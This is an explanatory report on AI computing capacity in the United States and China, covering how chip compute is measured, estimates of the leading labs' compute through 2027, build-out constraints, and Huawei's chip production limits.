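# AI compute in the United States and China, and what it implies for AI progress through 2027

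## What is AI compute, and how is it counted?

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them, on the theory that a country with less compute will build weaker AI, or build it later. Estimates of the gap between the two countries are uncertain partly because companies keep some of the relevant facts private. They also depend on what one counts, which is the source of much of the public disagreement.

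### What the chips do

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers together. An AI chip does these multiplications in bulk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, explains in its study of Huawei's chips that an AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it holds the data and feeds it to the logic die. HBM is made of stacked memory dies. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell family combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

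Labs divide these chips among training, research experiments and inference. A training run produces a model by adjusting its weights over a vast amount of data. Research experiments are the many smaller runs that labs use to decide which ideas to include in the big one. Inference means running a finished model, for the lab's own staff or for customers, and chip time spent serving customers can't be used for research.

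A lab's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024 a larger share went to research and development, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments also took most of the research and development compute in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of the company's total.

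### FLOP, H100e and B300e

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is a total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. (Writers often use "FLOPs" for both, which causes endless confusion.)

Speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to multiply, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, then partly to 8 and now 4. Comparing chips therefore requires a common number format, usually 8 bits. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which has an 8-bit peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts other chips to H100-equivalents, or H100e, by dividing their 8-bit peak by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s,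 comes to 0.66 H100e.

Some analysts prefer a newer unit, the B300-equivalent (B300e). The B300, a Blackwell chip, was Nvidia's flagship when the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Its 8-bit peak is about 4,500 to 5,000 teraFLOP/s, depending on the server, so one B300 equals 2.3 to 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI uses a ratio of 2.53 for Blackwell systems generally. With the ratio rounded to 2.5, one million B300e equals 2.5 million H100e.

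The number format can substantially change a comparison between chips. The B300 reaches 13,500 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits, which is 6.8 times the H100's 8-bit speed. That ratio mixes formats because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as China's Huawei Ascend 950 at 4 bits, but only about five times as fast at 8 bits.

These are all theoretical speeds. Real workloads always run slower, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from each other. The share of the theoretical speed that a workload achieves is called utilisation, and it differs between makers. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice than their H100e figure suggests, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's.

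### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

H100e measures arithmetic, but some work is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data out of its memory. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes and do 1,979 trillion operations per second, so it needs to do about 590 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Training meets that condition fairly easily, because the developer feeds in thousands of words at once and the chip uses each weight it reads from memory for all of them. Inference meets it less consistently. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt together, much as in training. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read its weights again for each token. If the chip is serving a single user and each weight takes up one byte, it does only two operations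 per byte read, a multiplication and an addition, and runs at about 0.3% of its arithmetic peak.

A provider can get around this by serving about 300 users in one batch, so that they share each reading of the weights. But each conversation has its own stored context, which users can't share, and bigger batches make each user wait longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cheap and fast tokens, including the limits set by arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency.

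Arithmetic speed is therefore the better measure for training and prefill, while bandwidth is better for decode. The table converts five chips by both measures, using specifications from Epoch AI and from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Chip | 8-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | H100s, by arithmetic | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100s, by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
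| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500–5,000 | 2.3–2.5 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The choice hardly matters for the B300, but it does for the H200, which has the same logic die as the H100 but better memory, so IFP rates it higher for inference. It matters most for the Ascend 950DT, which is worth half an H100 in training and slightly more than one in decode. A count in H100e therefore understates how well a stock of such chips can serve users, though Huawei's software problems reduce the performance they deliver in practice.

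The choice of measure also affects growth rates. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) proposes a measure that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is the capacity that exists on a given date, and the flow is what sales add to it in a quarter or a year. The two give different pictures of AI compute because the industry is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold a little over 13 million H100e in total by the end of 2025 and puts its 2026 output at 23 million, more than all its earlier sales combined. A buyer that kept all its Nvidia chips but got no new ones in 2026 would see its share of all Nvidia compute fall by nearly two thirds.

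This also explains why two headlines seem to clash. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures a flow, the compute of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the stock, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge in sales.

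Chips take time to go into use after they are sold. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters for Nvidia's chips. Older chips also stay in use after a new family arrives. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so it keeps using the same chips for several years.

### Whose compute is it?

There are four reasonable ways to assign compute to a country. One can count the chips located there (installed compute), the chips its companies own, the chips its companies use in any country (accessible compute), or only the chips its frontier labs use. These counts differ because companies often rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

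Suppose the world has 1,000 chips. American cloud companies own 800 in the United States. American frontier labs use 500 of these, and other American businesses use 300. The same cloud companies own another 100 in Malaysia and rent them all to Chinese firms. Chinese firms own and use the last 100, in China. Of the 200 chips that Chinese firms use in total, frontier labs use 50, and the other 150 run services such as shopping sites and video feeds.

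| What one counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by location | 800 | 100 | 8 to 1 |
| Chips by owner | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| Chips by user | 800 | 200 | 4 to 1 |
| Chips that frontier labs use | 500 | 50 | 10 to 1 |

The American lead in this example ranges from fourfold to tenfold, though every count is correct. Which ratio to use depends on the question. Ownership matters for who could cut off whose access, and use matters for what a country's developers could train. Real estimates differ in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts 72% of the AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, but it counts chips by location, so it assigns rented chips to the country that hosts them.

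The count for frontier labs is the most relevant to the race between models, but its boundaries are the least clear. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of companies that also use AI chips to rank posts and place advertisements, and Epoch AI admits that it can't cleanly separate this use from frontier work. Microsoft and Amazon also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and the choice to include or exclude the chips they use for this may change the two labs' totals by 10 to 25%.

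### What counts as a model generation

Nvidia's chip families are, in order, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell (which includes the B300), Rubin, and Feynman, which should ship in 2028. Rubin is only now arriving. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported Rubin's first results on MLPerf, an industry speed test, in September 2026. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, which matters a lot when electricity is scarce.

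The chapters below define "the next two model generations" by this hardware, because the phrase has no standard meaning. The first generation is the models that labs train mainly on the Blackwell-class systems in place in late 2026, and the second is those they train on the Rubin-class systems and larger sites arriving in 2027. "Class" is meant loosely, since Google and Anthropic also train on chips that Nvidia didn't design. Labs' version numbers don't follow this definition, since a lab can give an old model a new number after some further training, or move to much bigger hardware and change only a decimal.

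### Where the estimates come from

No government or company publishes a full count, so every figure is a reconstruction.

Estimates of AI compute usually start with company filings. Companies mostly don't disclose how many chips they sell, so analysts divide Nvidia's reported revenue among chip models at estimated prices. Epoch AI warns that the uncertainty is often significant. Analysts can also estimate compute from what labs spend on renting chips, but they have to guess the hourly price.

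Power disclosures are more direct. OpenAI has said that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. But a megawatt can support very different amounts of compute. By Epoch's figures, it can run about 690 H100s, or enough Blackwell chips to equal 1,210 H100e. Companies also often don't specify whether they mean IT power, which is what the computers can draw, or the power of the whole site including cooling, which can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as large.

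Estimates based on power and on spending can be checked against each other when both are available. OpenAI's rental spending implies that it had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is close to the estimate based on its power. The two measures don't agree as well for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. The difference could come from cheaper chips, growth late in the year, or an error in OpenAI's memo.

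Satellite images show a site's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, from which analysts can estimate how much electricity it could use. The images can't show which chips are inside or who is renting them, but press reports name Anthropic as the tenant of one big Amazon campus in Indiana. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is also the likely tenant of another Amazon campus in Mississippi, though this is less obvious.

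Customs records cover chips that cross borders, but their product codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas. The importing and exporting countries' records may also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets this gap as a possible sign of smuggling. Indictments and news reports also provide evidence of smuggling, but only of the cases that were detected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses them to estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025.

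Analysts use supply-chain models to estimate how many chips China makes itself. They take a scarce component, such as HBM, estimate how much of it a manufacturer can get, and work out how many finished chips that allows. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026, the same number that Huawei itself expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. But the accuracy of such a model depends on guesses about stockpiles, smuggled parts and factory yields, all of which Huawei has reason to hide.

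The evidence for China is thinner throughout. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data that cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are probably the hardest to count. Those rentals are legal, and a US agency was still trying to map them in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

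## How much compute do the US labs have, and how much more will they have in 2027?

The five AI developers with the most compute are probably all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's lab, formerly xAI). Together they had about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, including compute for both research and serving customers. OpenAI alone probably has 5 to 7 million now, and would have 12 million or more in 2027 if its own forecast is right.

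### OpenAI's growth, step by step

OpenAI's total is the easiest to estimate, because OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its power capacity year by year. Epoch AI converts that power to H100e by assuming that the chips OpenAI added matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, which allows time for installation. The table gives the results Epoch AI published in September 2026. Its last column is calculated by division.

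| Year-end | Power (GW) | Compute (H100e) | Added power (GW) | Added compute (H100e) | H100e per added megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | | | |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 0.4 | 283,000 | about 710 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1.3 | 1,357,000 | about 1,040 |

Power roughly tripled each year, but compute grew 3.7-fold and then 4.5-fold, because newer chips provide more compute per megawatt. The 2024 figure is close to the H100's 690 per megawatt. The 2025 figure is between that and Blackwell's 1,210, so roughly two thirds of the new power must have gone to Blackwell.

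The early growth rates are approximate because OpenAI rounded its figures, so "0.2 GW" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. The error would be larger if OpenAI meant whole-site power, not IT power. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance. In that case, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

### The other four labs

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
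|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
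| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its sites |

For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025. About 3.7 million came from TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and the rest from Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of the total was running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Those two guesses make the interval very wide, and DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI.

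Epoch AI estimates the compute of Meta's lab the same way. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half to the lab and half to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. This split is a rough guess, which Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy". The estimate also includes about 90,000 H100e that Meta rented.

The estimate of Anthropic's compute is based on the OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. About half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per megawatt than Nvidia's or Google's. The estimate would be only 15% lower if Trainium2's share were 80% instead of 20%, so the exact share matters much less than whether the memo is accurate.

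SpaceXAI is the simplest case. Its two Colossus sites near Memphis held about 554,000 H100e, and it had perhaps 60,000 elsewhere. (A later run of Epoch AI's model gives 635,000 in total.)

### Where the labs are in late 2026

In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of this year. Neither lab appears to have published a power figure since, but their spending allows a rough check of those forecasts.

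OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 1.1 GW, so a gigawatt cost about $14 billion for the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. At the 2025 price, that would pay for an average of 3.5 GW, which is consistent with growth from 1.9 GW in January to nearly 6 GW in December.

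Prices may have risen, though. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay the cloud company Nscale $45 billion for 460 megawatts over six years (Kobie 2026, *Reports*). That is about $16 billion per gigawatt per year, and at this price OpenAI would reach only about 4.6 GW. The forecast for OpenAI therefore looks about right or slightly high. If the new chips are mostly Blackwell, 4.6 to 6 GW is equivalent to 5 to 7 million H100e.

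The forecast for Anthropic looks more doubtful. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's filing for a stock market listing (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That is nearly as much as it spent on cloud compute in all of 2025, but it amounts to only $22 billion a year, less than half of OpenAI's planned spending. Anthropic has also committed to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). At Nscale's price, this would cover an average of 4.3 GW over the year, and presumably less at the start. Anthropic's Amazon and Google chips are probably cheaper, while its short-term rentals cost more. A reasonable guess for the end of 2026 is 3 to 5 GW, or about 3 to 5 million H100e.

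Much of Anthropic's compute growth this year came from renting existing capacity. In May it rented all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Later deals with SpaceX raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029. According to the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), either side can end the original agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may not keep this capacity through 2029.

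SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI, has correspondingly less compute. The two Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million of that remained for SpaceXAI, or somewhat less depending on how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic uses. Google was due to take another 110,000 chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, from October.

The newest compute estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab are for the end of 2025. Both labs surely have more now. Meta's Prometheus campus alone was on course to have 1 million H100e in October 2026, as much as Meta's whole lab had at the end of 2025.

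### What the labs plan for 2027

OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by December 2027, its power would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year over 2026 and 2027, compared with threefold a year before that. With Blackwell chips, 10 to 12 GW would give OpenAI roughly 12 to 14 million H100e, and Rubin chips should raise that number.

It's not obvious where all of this compute will come from. By early 2027, the five largest sites that Epoch AI links to OpenAI should hold about 3.2 million H100e in total, though OpenAI shares two of the sites with Microsoft. Several other campuses in OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme are under construction, but some of the biggest will be ready too late. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e at that site in the last quarter of 2028. OpenAI also rents from many smaller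 data centres that Epoch AI doesn't track, which account for part of the gap.

Anthropic has no comparable public target. It has signed for 14.8 GW in 11 months, on top of 1 to 2 GW reserved earlier, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Only some of this will arrive in 2027. The contracts include up to 5 GW from Amazon and about 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs. The TPUs are due from 2027 to 2031, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

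### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic rents compute from companies like these. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

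The owners have many other uses for their chips. Recommendation systems probably take about half of Meta's. Google rents chips to outside customers, and smaller developers train models for images, biology and robotics or run open-weight language models. Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running, and the five labs' 6.1 million made up 38% of them. If they take two quarters, 12 million were running and the labs' share was about half. The five labs therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI concluded.

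As long as a lab uses only part of the world's compute, its own compute can grow faster than chip production if it takes a larger share. Suppose two labs together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's total.

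The five labs together start from 38%, so the same difference in growth rates would give them all the world's compute sooner, by early 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then. Rentals between labs, such as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, don't change the five-lab total. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, from around $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

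The limit is unlikely to constrain the labs in 2027. If the world's operating stock of AI compute has tripled to about 48 million H100 equivalents, OpenAI and Anthropic now use between 17% and 25% of it.

### The largest sites

The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Big sites make it easier to train one large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The table shows selected records and the next sites due. The dates from 2027 on are projections.

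| Date | Site | User | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (now Anthropic) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI and others | 1.1 million |
| Early 2027 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI and others | 1.8 million |
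| October 2027 | Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | Unknown | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |

If the Cedar Rapids site opens on time, the record will have grown 3.2-fold in about 16 months, doubling roughly every ten months. This is slower than the trend so far. Sites on this scale are hard to hide from satellites, but a company could add chips to an existing campus faster than Epoch AI expects.

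### What could slow the build-out

**Electricity.** Labs are now buying their own power supply. Anthropic agreed in November to pay $3.4 billion for gas generation equipment, the largest purchase of its kind by an AI company, according to Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. Grid power can take much longer. OpenAI's Project Camellia in Georgia plans to contract 3.2 GW from the local utility, to be delivered in stages between 2028 and 2032, and the utility may cut the supply by up to 1 GW when demand is high (Radar Digital, *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*, 2026). Such delays mostly affect compute after 2027, because sites due in 2027 must already be well into construction.

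**Chips, memory and packaging.** A shortage of processors, high-bandwidth memory or the advanced packaging that joins them can hold up finished chips. Rental prices show that supply is tight. They rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Google's deal with SpaceX, at $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, works out at about $11.50 per chip-hour, compared with $3.30 to $3.96 for long-term Blackwell contracts in August 2025. Google agreed to pay about three times as much even though it designs its own chips and probably owns more compute than any other company. We can't tell from these prices which part is scarce, and a shortage of finished data centres would raise them too.

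**Local opposition.** In a Gallup poll in March, 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. In a Pew survey in the summer, 54% said that data centres are mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. So far the effect on large projects seems modest. The same map shows 96 large sites in operation or under construction, and eight projects that have been contested, blocked or cancelled. But in November's midterm elections, candidates who favour moratoriums or stricter conditions won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has big plans. OpenAI's executives then discussed whether to revise their capacity expectations for 2027 but had not decided to cut or postpone anything, Radar Digital reports, citing the Wall Street Journal.

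According to its filing, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute over the 12 months from October 2026, which is about four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. It also has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it can pay for 2027 even if its revenue stops growing. The later years will be harder to pay for, because it owes another $381 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Some contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

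Other companies share this risk. Cape Fear Advisors describes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* a financing vehicle that leases Google chips to Anthropic and has about $35 billion of debt. The chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic's growth faltered, lenders would probably be more cautious about financing the next round of data centres.

### Do longer lead times slow growth?

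In 2025, Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. A lab can rent a few thousand chips within days and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors want to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer lead times should slow growth. OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if the 2025 trend continued, but only around 2035 with the longer lead times.

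So far, growth has sped up instead. OpenAI's spending on compute rose 2.4-fold in 2025, and the company planned to triple it in 2026. Construction has also been faster than Epoch AI expected. Colossus 2 went from no working chips to 1.1 million H100e in about 16 months. The 2025 article gave an expected date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion, but Epoch AI now projects that the site will have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

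Epoch AI's assumption that investors would be cautious has held up worst. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. Its commitments now total $900.9 billion. Long lead times led Anthropic to sign earlier, whereas Epoch AI had expected them to make investors wait.

Long lead times are still a serious problem for the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects are behind schedule, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices well above those of its long contracts. That spending helped turn the previous quarter's $974 million profit into a $567 million loss, according to *Anthropic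 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Labs can pay to get compute sooner only while other companies have compute to give up. If the leading labs absorb most of the world's supply around 2028, they will have to wait for new factories and power plants, and the slowdown Epoch AI predicted could then arrive, a few years late. OpenAI already forecasts that its power growth will slow to about twofold in 2027.

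## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Huawei, by far the largest Chinese producer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Their combined rated performance is 880,000 H100e, about half of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100e. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese factories could probably make the processors for several million AI chips a year, but they can't yet make enough memory to go with them.

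### Processor dies

Huawei's recent AI chips, sold as Ascend, each contain two logic dies. Many of the earlier dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. US rules forbade this trade, but Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies through a shell company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that this stock would run out by about the middle of 2026. Huawei now depends mostly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, for dies.

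Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yield (the share of dies that work) below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950.

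Even so, SMIC seems to have enough capacity. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of the 950's size. If 40% of them work, one wafer is enough for 28 chips, which use two dies each. Making 1.5 million chips in a year would therefore take about 4,500 wafers a month, or 7 to 8% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories.

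Other companies also want these wafers, and SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). The company doesn't expect the shortage to end soon (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

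SMIC has few idle machines, but its 93.7% utilization rate covers everything it makes, including much simpler chips. Ascends need so few wafers that SMIC could make more Ascends by cutting back on phone processors. Wafers would seriously limit Ascend production if memory became plentiful.

### High-bandwidth memory

China made its AI chips with imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US government announced export controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but didn't require full compliance until December 31, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign stacks acquired by Chinese companies in total.

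Most of that stockpile is now gone. Epoch AI estimates what is left by subtracting the memory Huawei has used from the memory it received. The 13 million stacks hold 16 gigabytes (GB) each, or 208 million GB in total, and Huawei received perhaps 80% of that, or 166 million GB. It used about 122 million GB on the 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs it made in late 2024 and 2025, including memory lost in failed packages. That left about 45 million GB at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei's share is a guess, and if it was 90%, the remaining memory was enough for 410,000 more 910Cs.

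The replacement has to come mainly from CXMT, China's biggest memory maker. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest supplier of ordinary memory, but stacking memory dies is much harder. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that CXMT's yield is 20 to 30% for HBM3E, the type that brings in most HBM revenue worldwide. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, gets about 70%. In late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months.

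It is going ahead despite such poor yields because Chinese chip designers are desperate for HBM. Memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50%, Reuters reports.

CXMT could make far more HBM by converting its ordinary production lines. Patel and colleagues calculated that it could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its wafers. But it would need more equipment and would have to make less ordinary memory, which a shortage has made very profitable. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times as high as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026).

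### Packaging

In the last stage, a packaging company mounts the logic dies and the memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very fine wiring. If this fails, all the parts may be wasted. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, so it is probably a smaller problem than memory for now.

Manufacturing failures will matter more for Huawei's next chips. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the Ascend 970 in 2028, but SMIC's transistors will hardly get denser in that time. Most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both make failures more likely and more expensive.

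Production is also slow. An Ascend takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the package, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If that is still true, Ascends must start production by about April 2027 to be ready by the end of that year.

### Huawei's output in 2026

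The table breaks down Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips by chip type and memory source. The last column multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, so its values are approximate and don't quite add up to Epoch's total.

| Chip | Likely source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper Chinese memory (not HBM) | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | What is left of the stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
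| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Half of these chips contain no HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei designed it for prefill. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate because they rest on the assumption that unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors came from illegal HBM sales.

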